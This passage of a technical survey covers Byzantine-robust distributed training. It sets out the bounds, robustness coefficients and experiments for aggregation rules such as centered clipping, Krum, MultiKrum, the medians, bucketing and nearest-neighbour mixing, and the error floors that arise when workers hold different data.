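Each vector's pull is its difference from v, and the rule shortens any pull longer than τ to length τ. Each pass moves v by the average pull, so the f Byzantine workers can move it by at most fτ/n. In the seven-gradient example, with two false values of −5, a starting guess of 1 and τ = 0.5, the seven pulls are −0.5, −0.5, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Their average moves v to 0.9, while the plain average of the gradients is −0.67. Starting from 0, one pass would reach only 0.21, so a poor guess needs several passes. Each pass takes time proportional to n, compared with n² for Krum.

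Let ρ² be the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and E₀ the expected squared error of the starting guess. If at most 10% of the workers are Byzantine, then after l passes the expected squared distance from the honest mean is at most

3(9.7f/n)ˡ · E₀ + 4000(f/n)ρ².

When exactly 10% of workers are Byzantine, each pass removes only 3% of the bound's first term, and the second term is 400ρ². The bound therefore allows an output 20 times as far from the honest mean as honest vectors are from each other. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve the constants.

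Their theorem for non-convex losses covers any rule with an expected squared error of at most c(f/n)ρ², applied to worker momentum. It requires an L-smooth loss, unbiased gradients with noise of at most σ² and the same data distribution for all honest workers. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the expected squared gradient, averaged over T rounds, is of order

σ · √((1/n + cf/n)/T),

leaving out the smoothness and the starting loss. No part of this bound stays fixed as T grows, so there is no error floor. The guarantee says little about speed, though. With c = 4000, 100 workers and 10 of them Byzantine, the formula requires about 400 times as many rounds as a single honest machine would need. Karimireddy and colleagues also combine worker momentum with a correction that reduces noise further, which improves the rate from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3).

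Centered clipping was tested by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, or 11 for the reversed-gradient attack. Momentum generally improved every rule, including Krum and the marginal median, and centered clipping did best in almost every test. Without momentum, all the rules, including centered clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under the shift attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Centered clipping has some memory because it starts from its previous output, but it doesn't remember individual workers, so the limit on shuffled vectors still applies.

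### Resilient averaging of momentums

Centered clipping needs a radius τ that suits the noise, and its theorem holds only when a small share of the workers are Byzantine. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* raised both objections in 2022 and showed that the older rules also work with momentum, for any f below n/2.

The paper calls a rule F an (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule if, for every group S of n − f received vectors,

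‖F − mean of S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two vectors in S).

The condition has to hold for every such group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. It involves no probability, so anyone can check whether a rule satisfies it without knowing how the gradients arise. If all the honest vectors are equal, F must output that vector.

The marginal median meets the condition because, as in the 2018 proof, each coordinate of its output lies between two honest values. The error in each coordinate is then at most the largest distance between honest vectors, so the total error is at most √d times that distance. A second argument replaces √d with 2√(n − f), and the table uses the smaller of the two factors, written as Δ. Krum appears in the adapted form that counts n − f − 1 neighbours.

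| Rule | λ | λ for n = 20, f = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − f) | 0.43 |
| Average of the group with the smallest diameter | 2f/(n − f) | 0.86 |
| Geometric median | 1 + (n − f)/√(n(n − 2f)) | 2.1 |
| Adapted Krum | 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) | 2.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Δf/(n − f) | 3.2 |
| Marginal median | Δn/(2(n − f)) | 5.3 |
| Mean-around-median | 2Δf/(n − f) | 6.4 |

With worker momentum and a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen round is of order

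σ · √((1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f))/T).

The assumptions are the same as for the theorem on centered clipping. For Krum, they replace the 2017 condition that the noise must be zero wherever the gradient is zero.

The proof tracks two errors, which correspond to the noise and the lag in the table for β. The paper calls the spread of the honest momentums around their mean "drift", and the distance from that mean to the true gradient "deviation". Increasing β reduces drift but increases deviation. The proof measures progress by the loss plus a multiple of the squared deviation, because the loss alone can rise while the momentum is catching up with the true gradient.

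This also explains why the median can work here even though it fails on skewed gradients. Its error is at most λ times the distance between honest workers' momentums, and that distance goes to zero as β approaches 1. Momentum is also much less skewed than a single gradient because it averages over many rounds.

For n = 20 and f = 6, the bound for Krum requires about 76 times as many rounds as one honest machine, ignoring constants. The bound also gets worse as honest workers join. The paper attributes this to median-based outputs varying more with larger n, but a better explanation is that the criterion uses the largest distance between honest vectors. That distance grows like √n in the worst case, but with Gaussian noise in high dimension it hardly changes as n grows.

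The experiments comprised 7,560 runs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 5 Byzantine workers (out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10) and β = 0.99, the rules that meet the criterion were about as accurate as averaging without an attack. Without momentum (β = 0), some attacks seriously reduced accuracy. A rule that filters gradients only by length failed on CIFAR-10 with or without momentum, so momentum alone was not enough. Centered clipping at β = 0.99 resisted the small coordinated shift but did much worse against flipped labels, while at β = 0.9 it could do well.

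### Variance reduction

Momentum takes many rounds to average the noise away. *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) introduces Byz-VR-MARINA, a method in which workers measure changes in the gradient. These changes can contain much less noise than the gradient itself.

1. With a small probability p, all honest workers compute the gradient on their entire datasets.
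2. In the other rounds, each worker draws a mini-batch and computes its gradient at both the new and the previous parameters. It sends the difference, which it may compress, and the server adds this to the previous aggregated gradient.
3. The server applies a robust rule to the results and takes a step.

The noise in a gradient difference is at most proportional to the length of the last step, so it shrinks as the steps get shorter. The two data points from earlier, with losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x − 3)², have gradients 1 and −1 at x = 2, so a mini-batch gradient there is very noisy. But moving from x = 2.1 to x = 2 changes both gradients by −0.1, so the difference has no noise.

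The theorem doesn't need an upper limit on the gradient noise. It requires a finite dataset on each worker, a smooth loss and a limit on how much the differences vary between mini-batches. Honest workers may have different data. If G² bounds the mean squared distance between their true gradients and the overall gradient, the expected squared gradient at a random round is at most

2Φ/(γT) + 24c(f/n)G²/p,

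where Φ depends on the starting point and c is the constant of the aggregation rule. The first term falls like 1/T, so a gradient of length ε takes on the order of ε⁻² rounds instead of ε⁻⁴. The second is an error floor, which disappears if all workers have the same data. Krum and the medians have a suitable constant c only if the server first averages the vectors in small random groups, a step called bucketing.

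The method's main drawback is that it needs full gradients. With 10,000 examples per worker and batches of 100, if workers compute full gradients with probability p = 1%, those rounds take about as much computation as all the others combined. But the floor is then 100 times as high as with full gradients in every round. The method also suits small datasets better than language-model training, where a full gradient could require a pass over trillions of words.

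Gorbunov and colleagues tested logistic regression on a9a, a standard binary classification dataset, with four honest workers and one Byzantine worker, all with access to the full data. Their method approached the minimum loss at an exponential rate under each attack, which none of the baselines did. This loss is strongly convex, so the test doesn't show how the method performs on neural networks.

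### Three methods from 2026

Three papers from 2026 extend worker momentum to compressed messages, losses that are not L-smooth and the optimiser Muon. All three cover honest workers with different data, so each bound has an error floor. Momentum doesn't remove this floor, as Ruan and colleagues also found.

| Method | What the theorem bounds | Rate | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-DM21 | expected squared gradient at a random round | T^(−1/2) | 32κG² |
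| Byz-VR-DM21 | expected squared gradient at a random round | T^(−2/3) | 32κG² |
| Byz-NSGDM | smallest expected gradient length | T^(−1/4) | 4κ′G |
| Byzantine-robust Muon | average expected nuclear norm of the gradient | T^(−1/4) | 4aG/(1 − 4aB) |

κ is the rule's worst-case squared error divided by the variance of the honest vectors, and κ′ is a similar ratio of unsquared distances. For Muon, a measures the rule's error relative to the average distance between honest vectors, and G and B bound how much the workers' true gradients differ. A rate of T^(−1/2) for the squared gradient norm is equivalent to T^(−1/4) for the norm.

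*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* introduces Byz-DM21, in which each worker applies a running average to its gradients and then again to the result. The worker sends only the largest entries of the change since its last message, and the server keeps a running copy of each worker's vector. The paper proves that the second average roughly halves the variance when new gradients have a small weight. This also doubles the average age of the gradients, and a single average with half the weight on new gradients would achieve the same variance and age. The second average has a clearer benefit with compression, where it reduces one of the error terms in the bound.

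Byz-VR-DM21 also uses gradient differences on the same example, so it requires each example's gradient to change at a limited rate. In the main experiment, on a9a, 8 of 20 workers were Byzantine and workers sent 10% of the coordinates. Both versions converged quickly under four attacks, while the training loss of Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated strongly.

**Byz-NSGDM.** *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed smoothness limit L with L₀ + L₁ times the largest gradient between the two points being compared. This covers losses such as x⁴, whose curvature grows without limit. A fixed learning rate can produce steps that are too long on such a loss, so the server divides the aggregated momentum by its length, as Yang and colleagues had done for ordinary smooth losses. Every step then has length γ. Apart from a term of order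 γ², the loss falls whenever the true gradient is more than twice as long as the aggregate's error. When the true gradient is shorter than that, the method still takes full steps, even if the aggregate is mostly error, so the learning rate has to be small.

The tests used 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine. On MNIST, with workers holding very different digits, the method reached 86% accuracy against reversed gradients. Momentum without normalisation reached about 82% with a falling learning rate and at most 79% with a constant one. The methods did about equally well under flipped labels.

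Bolatov and colleagues also trained a GPT with about 400,000 parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of characters, out of 65, among which the model spreads its prediction. With Krum, Byz-NSGDM ended at 10.3 under reversed gradients, 10.7 under an attack that begins honestly and then reverses the mean, and 10.7 under the small coordinated shift. With the geometric and marginal medians, it ended between 10.1 and 10.7. Before applying each rule, the server replaced every vector with an average of its nearest neighbours, so this is not a test of Krum alone. The unnormalised methods ended at around 11 to 12.6, so Byz-NSGDM had a modest advantage.

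**Byzantine-robust Muon.** Muon computes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of each weight matrix's momentum and moves the weights along UVᵀ, so every direction present in the momentum gets a step of the same size. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* applies a robust rule to the workers' momentum before this step. It measures the gradient by its nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is never smaller than the Frobenius norm. The noise and the differences between workers also count for more in the nuclear norm.

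The theorem requires 4aB < 1, but a can't in general be smaller than ½, even with one Byzantine worker. Suppose one received vector is 1 and all the others are 0. The rule has to output 0, because the odd vector may be Byzantine. If that vector is honest, the error is half the average distance between the honest vectors. In the worst case, the floor is therefore at least 2G, however small the Byzantine share.

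The main test trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds, with data split very unevenly across 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. Under an attack that adapts to the training run, Muon reached 74% accuracy, compared with 41% for the next best optimiser, which uses only the sign of each entry. Without an attack they reached 88% and 54%, so the attack lowered both by about 13 or 14 points, and Muon's lead comes mostly from learning faster. In a fairer comparison, Muon and an optimiser that scales each matrix to a fixed length both started from the same trained model. Reversed gradients lowered Muon's accuracy by 1.9 points less than the other optimiser's, and under a second attack the difference was too small to be certain.

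The researchers also trained a 38-million-parameter language model on short stories, with seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. The strongest attack raised Muon's perplexity per byte from 1.875 to 1.938, and that of AdamW, a standard optimiser, from 2.268 to 2.358. The choice of aggregation rule mattered only under strong attacks. In the milder image tests, a bucketed average matched or beat the geometric median. When the attacker queried the rule in each round to pick the most harmful of four candidate vectors, accuracy fell to 10% with the average and 36.5% with the geometric median.

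Longer memory did not always improve accuracy. Under the adaptive attack on ResNet-18, Muon reached 73% accuracy without momentum. With momentum, it reached 51% when each new gradient had a weight of 3% in the running average, 74% at 10% and 83% at 30%. At a weight of 3%, the gradients in the running average have a mean age of 32 rounds, which is a long delay in a run of 500 rounds.

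## 2022 to 2026: one coefficient for comparing the rules

The momentum theorems work with many aggregation rules, so choosing a rule requires measuring how far each one can stray from the honest mean. The angle criterion of 2017 doesn't provide this measure, because whether a rule meets it depends partly on the noise in the current round. Blanchard and colleagues also assumed that all honest vectors are independent draws whose mean is the true gradient. Momentum vectors break this assumption because they average over older parameters, and workers with different data break it because their gradients have different means.

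Resilient averaging, from 2022, needs no probability, but it measures a rule's error against the largest distance between two honest vectors, which a single unusual worker can determine. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the largest distance with an average. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F − mean of S‖² ≤ κ · V,

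where V is the variance of S, the average squared distance of its vectors from their mean. Like resilient averaging, the criterion covers every possible honest group and makes no assumption about where the vectors come from. A smaller κ also means a lower error floor when workers hold different data.

The new criterion immediately improved some guarantees. Every (f, κ)-robust rule satisfies the resilient-averaging condition with λ = √(κ/2). For the marginal median with n = 20 and f = 6, this lowers λ from 5.3 to about 2.5, and the new value doesn't grow with the number of workers or parameters. Bolatov and colleagues later adapted the proofs for the two medians to their version of the criterion, which uses unsquared distances.

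A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 5 also satisfies it with κ = 10, so a published κ may be far larger than necessary. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues therefore defined the robustness coefficient as the smallest κ that works. Any set of vectors gives a lower bound on this coefficient, but an upper bound requires a proof that covers all sets.

### A limit for every rule

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n = 17 and f = 4, and the server receives 13 zeros and 4 ones. If the 13 zeros are the honest group, their variance is zero, so the rule must output 0. But the honest group could instead be the 4 ones and 9 of the zeros, with mean 4/13 and variance 36/169. The output 0 then has a squared error of 16/169, which is 4/9 of the variance, and 4/9 is the value of f/(n − 2f) here.

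The same argument with n − f zeros and f ones gives a limit of f/(n − 2f), which grows without bound as f approaches n/2. When f = n/2, no rule can work, because either half of the vectors could be the honest one.

Allouah and colleagues proved upper bounds for four rules. For Krum, they use the adapted version that counts n − f − 1 neighbours.

| Rule | Upper bound on κ | n = 17, f = 4 | n = 17, f = 1 |
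|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Marginal median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 3.9 | 0.43 |
| Limit for every rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 | 0.07 |

Only the trimmed mean has a bound that shrinks in proportion to the Byzantine share. No better proof could give Krum or the two medians such a bound, because Allouah and colleagues also showed that these rules' coefficients are at least 1/3 whenever f is 1 or more. They gave no value for mean-around-median, and nobody else seems to have published one, although it can be derived from their analysis of nearest-neighbour mixing.

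### Krum's upper bound in three steps

Bareilles and colleagues lowered the constant in Krum's bound from 6 to about 5.83. In their proof, a vector's score is its average squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors, including itself at distance zero.

1. As in the other proofs that compare Krum's output with the honest mean, the winner's score is at most the average score of the vectors in S, which is at most 2V.
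2. The winner's n − f nearest vectors have at least n − 2f members in common with S. Averaged over these common members, the squared distance to the winner is at most 2rV and the squared distance to the honest mean is at most rV, where r = (n − f)/(n − 2f).
3. By the triangle inequality for root-mean-square distances, the winner is within √(2rV) + √(rV) of the honest mean. Squaring this gives κ ≤ (√2 + 1)² r.

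For n = 17 and f = 4, the bound is 8.4. This is only 3% better than the 2023 bound, because the 2023 proof uses the same approach but combines the two distances with a slightly looser inequality.

The lower bound uses values split almost evenly between 0 and 1. In an example with 17 workers, 8 send 1 and 9 send 0. Counting itself, each 0 has nine 0s and four 1s among its 13 nearest values, while each 1 has eight 1s and five 0s, so the 0s score lower and Krum outputs 0. If four of the 0s are false, the honest values are eight 1s and five 0s. Their mean is 8/13 and their variance is 40/169. The squared error of Krum's output is therefore 64/169, which is 1.6 times the variance.

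With one Byzantine worker, the honest group contains 8 ones and 8 zeros, and its mean is 0.5. Krum outputs one of the received numbers, so its squared error is 0.25, which equals the variance. The same would happen without any Byzantine worker. When all honest vectors are equally far from their mean, as they nearly are in high dimension, returning any one of them gives a squared error equal to the variance. Krum's coefficient therefore stays near 1 or above however small the Byzantine share is, and only a rule that combines several vectors can do better.

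### The exact coefficient of the marginal median

The example with 8 ones and 9 zeros also applies to both medians, since they output the majority value. Bareilles and colleagues leave open how close the published bounds for the medians and the trimmed mean are to the true coefficients. A short argument settles the question for the marginal median when the number of workers is odd.

If the median of one coordinate is t above the honest mean, with n = 17 and f = 4, then at least 9 values are at or above the median, and at most 4 of them are false. So at least 5 of the 13 honest values lie t or more above their own mean, and the others must balance them. The variance V of the honest values is smallest, at 0.625t², when 5 of them lie exactly t above the mean and the other 8 lie 5t/8 below it. Therefore t² is at most 1.6V, and the coefficient 1.6 equals the lower bound. The inequality also holds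 for vectors, because both sides add up over the coordinates.

For odd n, the coefficient is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). At 17 workers and f = 4, the 2023 bound of 8.3 was about five times too high. Even for small f, the true value doesn't fall below 1, because honest values split into two groups can cause errors in a median as easily as in Krum.

### MultiKrum

Bareilles and colleagues list several experimental comparisons in which MultiKrum, the average of the m vectors with the lowest scores, did better than Krum, both in robustness and in speed. They prove that MultiKrum's coefficient is at most Krum's bound for every m up to n − f, and also at most

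r · (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)²

when m is larger than f. The second bound falls as m grows. If the Byzantine share is very small, it drops below Krum's bound once m exceeds about 17% of the workers. For n = 17 and f = 4, this happens at m = 9, and at m = 13, the largest value allowed, the bound is 5.3.

For the lower bound, suppose 4 honest workers send −1, 9 honest workers send 0 and 4 Byzantine workers send slightly less than 1. The zeros have the lowest scores, followed by the false values, which are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s are. MultiKrum with m = 13 therefore averages the zeros and the false values and outputs about 4/13, while the honest mean is −4/13. The attack adds 4 false values to the average and removes the −1s that would have balanced them. The ratio of the squared error to the variance of the honest values is about 64/36, or 1.8. In general, this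 ratio is 4f/(n − 2f), four times the limit for every rule, provided f is below n/3.

With 17 workers, the 2026 results therefore put Krum's coefficient between 1.6 and 8.4 and MultiKrum's between 1.8 and 5.3, so MultiKrum's true value could be higher or lower than Krum's. The same is true for other numbers of workers, because MultiKrum's published upper bound at m = n − f is always above n/(n − 2f) and Krum's published lower bound is always below it.

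### Narrowing the ranges

The upper bound for MultiKrum has an obvious defect. When one worker in a thousand is Byzantine, MultiKrum is nearly a plain average of honest vectors, but the bound is still above 1. The proof treats the deviations of the selected honest vectors from the honest mean as if they could all point the same way. But the deviations of all honest vectors add up to zero, so the sum over the selected ones has the same length as the sum over those left out, and there are at most f of the latter when m = n − f. Using this fact and leaving the rest of the proof unchanged gives

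κ ≤ (a + b(√2 + a))², where a = √(f/(n − f)) and b = √(f/(n − 2f)).

For small f, MultiKrum's coefficient is about 5.8f/n, so the rule reaches the optimal order without further processing. For n = 17 and f = 4, the coefficient is 3.5 instead of 5.3.

Krum's lower bound can rise as well. In one example, 9 honest vectors are equally far from each other and at squared distance 5 from their centre. Another 4 honest vectors are identical and lie at squared distance 13 from that centre, in a direction at right angles to the differences among the first 9. The 4 false vectors are also identical and lie at the same distance on the opposite side. For every vector, the squared distances to its 13 nearest vectors, counting itself, add up to 162. If the false vectors move slightly inwards, this sum falls most for them, so Krum selects one of them, with a squared error 3.57 times the honest variance. The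 same construction gives a ratio of (n/(n − 2f))² for any f below n/3, if the model has at least n − 2f parameters.

| f (n = 17) | Krum, 2026 bounds | MultiKrum, 2026 bounds | Krum, new lower bound | MultiKrum, new upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 to 6.2 | 0.27 to 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.1 to 6.7 | 0.62 to 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.6 to 8.4 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 3.57 | 3.49 |

With these bounds, MultiKrum with m = n − f has the smaller coefficient at every Byzantine share below one third, though the gap between the bounds is very narrow at f = 4. There, the marginal median's coefficient is exactly 1.6, which is lower than both. At f = 1 the median's coefficient is 1, so MultiKrum is clearly better.

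### Which proof for MultiKrum came first

Bareilles and colleagues write that no theoretical guarantee for MultiKrum existed before theirs. The 2017 sketch is consistent with this because it concerns a different rule, m-Krum, which reruns Krum after removing each winner.

The 2022 paper *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* is harder to reconcile with the claim. It proves a resilient-averaging bound for a MultiKrum that ignores the f furthest vectors when scoring, and this is the same rule that Bareilles and colleagues analyse. For m = n − f, the bound is

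λ = (1 + √r) · f/(n − f).

The squared distance between two honest vectors is at most 2(n − f)V, so this λ implies a coefficient of at most 2(n − f)λ². For n = 17 and f = 4, that is about 12, a much weaker bound than 5.3. It also grows in proportion to the number of workers when the Byzantine share is fixed. But for f = 1 it is 0.52, which is better than the 2026 paper's 2.0 and already below Krum's lower bound of 1. Earlier work had therefore already proved that MultiKrum is robust, but the 2026 paper was the first to bound its κ directly and the first to give a bound that stays constant as the system grows.

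### Bucketing

The server can also lower the error by processing the vectors before it applies a rule. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed one such step, bucketing, in a 2022 paper.

1. The server shuffles the n vectors at random.
2. It divides them into groups of s.
3. It averages each group and passes the averages to the aggregation rule.

Averaging s honest vectors reduces their variance by a factor of about s, but only on average over the shuffles. Suppose four honest workers send 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the server pairs them at random. One time in three, equal values are paired, so the averages are 1 and −1 and the variance is unchanged. Allouah and colleagues point out that Byzantine workers can do the most damage in such rounds.

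Bucketing also raises the Byzantine share. One false vector can corrupt a group's average, so f Byzantine workers can corrupt f of the n/s averages. Most of the averages must stay honest, which limits s to n/(2f). With 17 workers and f = 4, groups can have at most two vectors. Up to 4 of the resulting 9 averages can then be corrupted, so the Byzantine share can rise from 24% to 44%.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

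Allouah and colleagues replace the random groups with groups of similar vectors.

1. For each received vector, the server finds the n − f received vectors nearest to it, including the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of these n − f vectors.
3. It applies an aggregation rule to the n averages.

In the seven-gradient example, with values −5, −5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the five values nearest to each honest value, counting itself, are the honest ones. Mixing therefore replaces each honest value with the honest mean, 1.06. Each −5 becomes −1.46, because its five nearest values include three honest ones. Krum and the marginal median then both output 1.06, whereas without mixing Krum outputs 1.0 and the median outputs 0.9.

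The proof starts with any point p and the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it. This set differs from the honest group S in at most f vectors on each side, so the two averages differ only through these few vectors. The squared distance between the averages is at most 4f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from p to the vectors in S. If p is itself an honest vector, that average is 2V on average over S. After mixing, the variance of the honest vectors plus the squared shift of their mean is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) · V. A rule with coefficient κ adds its own error to this, and the combination has a coefficient of at most

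8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

As long as κ itself stays bounded, this is of order f/n, the best possible. For Krum with 1,000 workers and f = 10, mixing lowers the bound from 6.1 to 0.57. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* simplifies the bound for Krum with mixing to 56f/(n − 2f). Like Krum, mixing takes time of order n²d.

The bound is no improvement for larger Byzantine shares. With n = 17 and f = 4, Krum's bound rises from 8.7 to 24.

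The first step of the proof also gives the missing coefficient for mean-around-median. In each coordinate, that rule averages the n − f values nearest to the median, so p can be the median. The average squared distance from the median to the honest values is at most (1 + κ)V, where κ is the median's own coefficient. Mean-around-median therefore has a coefficient of at most 4f(1 + κ)/(n − f). For 17 workers, this bound is 3.2 with f = 4 and 0.5 with f = 1. The example that gives the lower bound for MultiKrum also applies to mean-around-median, so its coefficient at f = 4 is at least 1.8. Like MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, the rule reaches the optimal order without mixing.

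According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), mixing amounts to the server simulating one round of a serverless method in which each machine averages with its neighbours. The paper uses this connection to design steps with tighter bounds.

### A wrong estimate of f, and clipping

All these coefficients assume that the server has set f correctly. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* considers a server that prepares for f̂ Byzantine workers when only f exist. The limit on the coefficient is then of order f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 17 workers, preparing for 4 Byzantine workers when there is only 1 raises this ratio from 0.07 to 0.33, which weakens the guarantee.

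Many implementations also shorten long vectors before aggregating them. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) prove that shortening vectors to a fixed maximum length breaks (f, κ)-robustness. If all honest vectors are equal and longer than the limit, their variance is zero but the output is shorter than their mean, so no κ satisfies the definition. Their alternative shortens the longest vectors (6 of them for n = 17 and f = 4) to the length of the next longest. This adds at most 2f/(n − 2f) to the coefficient of any rule. They also give a coefficient for MultiKrum with mixing and credit it to the 2023 paper, which doesn't analyse MultiKrum.

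### What mixing did on MNIST

Allouah and colleagues tested both kinds of processing with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, on MNIST digits divided very unevenly among the workers. The workers sent momentum with β = 0.9 for 800 rounds. The table gives the accuracy under the most harmful of five attacks. Training without Byzantine workers reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
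|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Marginal median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Each figure is the highest accuracy reached at any point in a run, averaged over five runs. A server without test data could not identify that peak. The marginal median and the trimmed mean have identical results with bucketing because trimming 4 of the 9 bucket averages at each end leaves only the median.

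The coefficients predict little of this. The trimmed mean had the best bound in the 2023 table, but without mixing it did much worse than the geometric median. Mixing raised the marginal median's accuracy from 19% to 75%, although in this setting it also raises the guaranteed coefficient from 1.6 to 6.4. A coefficient describes the worst possible arrangement of vectors, which evidently did not occur in these runs. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean, whose coefficient was already of optimal order.

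Mixing didn't help in every case. Under the small coordinated shift, the geometric median reached 92% without mixing and 81% with it. But the Byzantine workers choose the attack, and when they reversed their gradients, the geometric median without mixing fell to 58%.

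## 2022 to 2026: error floors when workers hold different data

The coefficient κ describes one round of aggregation, but it also limits how small training can make the gradient. Momentum averages away noise, but not differences in the workers' data. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, their gradients differ in the same way in every round, and Byzantine workers can use that difference to disguise their false gradients throughout training.

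Let F be the average loss of the honest workers. The usual assumption is that the mean squared distance between their gradients and ∇F is at most G² + B²‖∇F‖². Much of the earlier theory used only G, which doesn't cover even simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Robust Distributed Learning* with a least-squares regression example that has two honest workers. One worker has the loss ½x² and the other has a constant loss, so their gradients are x and 0. The variance of the gradients is x²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² when x is large. But ∇F is x/2, so the full bound holds with equality when G = 0 and B = 1.

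### Deriving the floor

Suppose each honest worker computes its gradient on all its data, so there is no noise. The server applies a rule with coefficient κ, gets the output R, and takes a step with learning rate 1/L on an L-smooth loss.

1. Smoothness implies that the new loss is at most F(xₜ) − ‖∇F(xₜ)‖²/(2L) + ‖R − ∇F(xₜ)‖²/(2L). The middle term is the progress that an exact gradient would guarantee, and the last is the cost of the rule's error.
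2. By the definition of κ, the squared error ‖R − ∇F(xₜ)‖² is at most κ(G² + B²‖∇F(xₜ)‖²).
3. The loss therefore falls by at least [(1 − κB²)‖∇F(xₜ)‖² − κG²]/(2L).
4. Over T rounds, the loss can't fall by more than Δ₀, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. Adding up the rounds and multiplying by 2L/T gives

(1 − κB²) · (average of ‖∇F(xₜ)‖² over T rounds) ≤ 2LΔ₀/T + κG².

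The term 2LΔ₀/T is the usual optimisation error, which shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The term κG² doesn't depend on T, so it produces the error floor. For example, the marginal median with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, has κ = 1.6. If L = 1, Δ₀ = 10, G = 0.5 and B = 0, the bound on the average squared gradient is 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.42 after 1,000 rounds and still 0.402 after 10,000.

Dividing by 1 − κB² increases both terms. With B² = 0.5, this factor equals 0.2 in this example, and the bound after 1,000 rounds rises from 0.42 to 2.1. If κB² reaches 1, the rule's error may be as large as the gradient at every point, so the bound guarantees nothing.

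The table compares the rules' error floors, measured as the length of the gradient, for 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The floors for Krum and MultiKrum are calculated from upper bounds on κ, so the true floors may be lower.

| Rule | κ | Floor if B = 0 | Floor if B² = 0.1 | B² must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for every rule | 0.44 | 0.67G | 0.68G | 2.25 |
| Marginal median | 1.6 | 1.26G | 1.38G | 0.63 |
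| MultiKrum | at most 3.49 | 1.9G | 2.3G | 0.29 |
| Krum | at most 8.4 | 2.9G | 7.3G | 0.12 |

Training may also stop at a saddle point within the error floor, because an error of up to √κ·G can create a fake minimum there.

### Why no algorithm can remove it

More sophisticated methods than gradient descent with a robust rule can't avoid the floor either. The ambiguity between 13 zeros and 4 ones, which limits κ in a single round, can last a whole training run. Suppose 13 workers report gradients of the loss ½x² and 4 report gradients of ½(x − 1)². The honest workers' average loss has its minimum at 0 if the 4 are Byzantine, and at 4/13 if they are honest and 4 of the others are Byzantine. Whichever x the server chooses, the gradient of this loss has length at least 2/13 in one of the two cases.

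Keeping a record of each worker's gradients helps against noise but not here, because the 4 workers with unusual data send the same kind of gradient in every round, whether they are honest or not.

In general, Allouah and colleagues proved that the squared gradient that an algorithm can guarantee is at least

¼ · fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f).

For B = 0, the example reaches this limit exactly. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee anything once the Byzantine share f/n reaches the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²), which equals one half only if B = 0.

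A variation on the example shows why. Suppose 4 workers have the loss ½(x − z)², another 4 have ½x², and the other 9 have a constant loss, so they always send 0. Either group of 4 may be Byzantine. If the second group is, the honest workers' average gradient is 4(x − z)/13, and the variance of their gradients is exactly 2.25 times the square of that average, so G = 0 and B² = 2.25 for any z. The same values hold if the first group is Byzantine, but the minimum is then at 0 instead of z. The server can't tell which minimum is right, and the two can be arbitrarily far apart. The breakdown formula also gives B² = 2.25 for 4 Byzantine workers out of 17.

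In an experiment on MNIST, Allouah and colleagues gave each of 10 honest workers the images of a single digit, and added between 1 and 9 Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. They trained a logistic regression with Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, each after nearest-neighbour mixing. All four methods failed once the Byzantine share exceeded one quarter, starting at 4 Byzantine workers out of 14. The formula gives a breakdown point of one quarter when B² = 2. The experiment shows that these four methods fail at Byzantine shares well below one half, but another algorithm might have done better on the same data.

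The upper and lower bounds would match up to a constant if a rule reached the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), but nobody had found such a rule as of 2023. Mixing gives a κ of the same order as this minimum, so its error floor is of the same order as the lower bound when B is small. However, its guarantee stops holding at a lower Byzantine share than the limit allows. It is also unknown whether the slowdown by the factor 1 − κB² is unavoidable.

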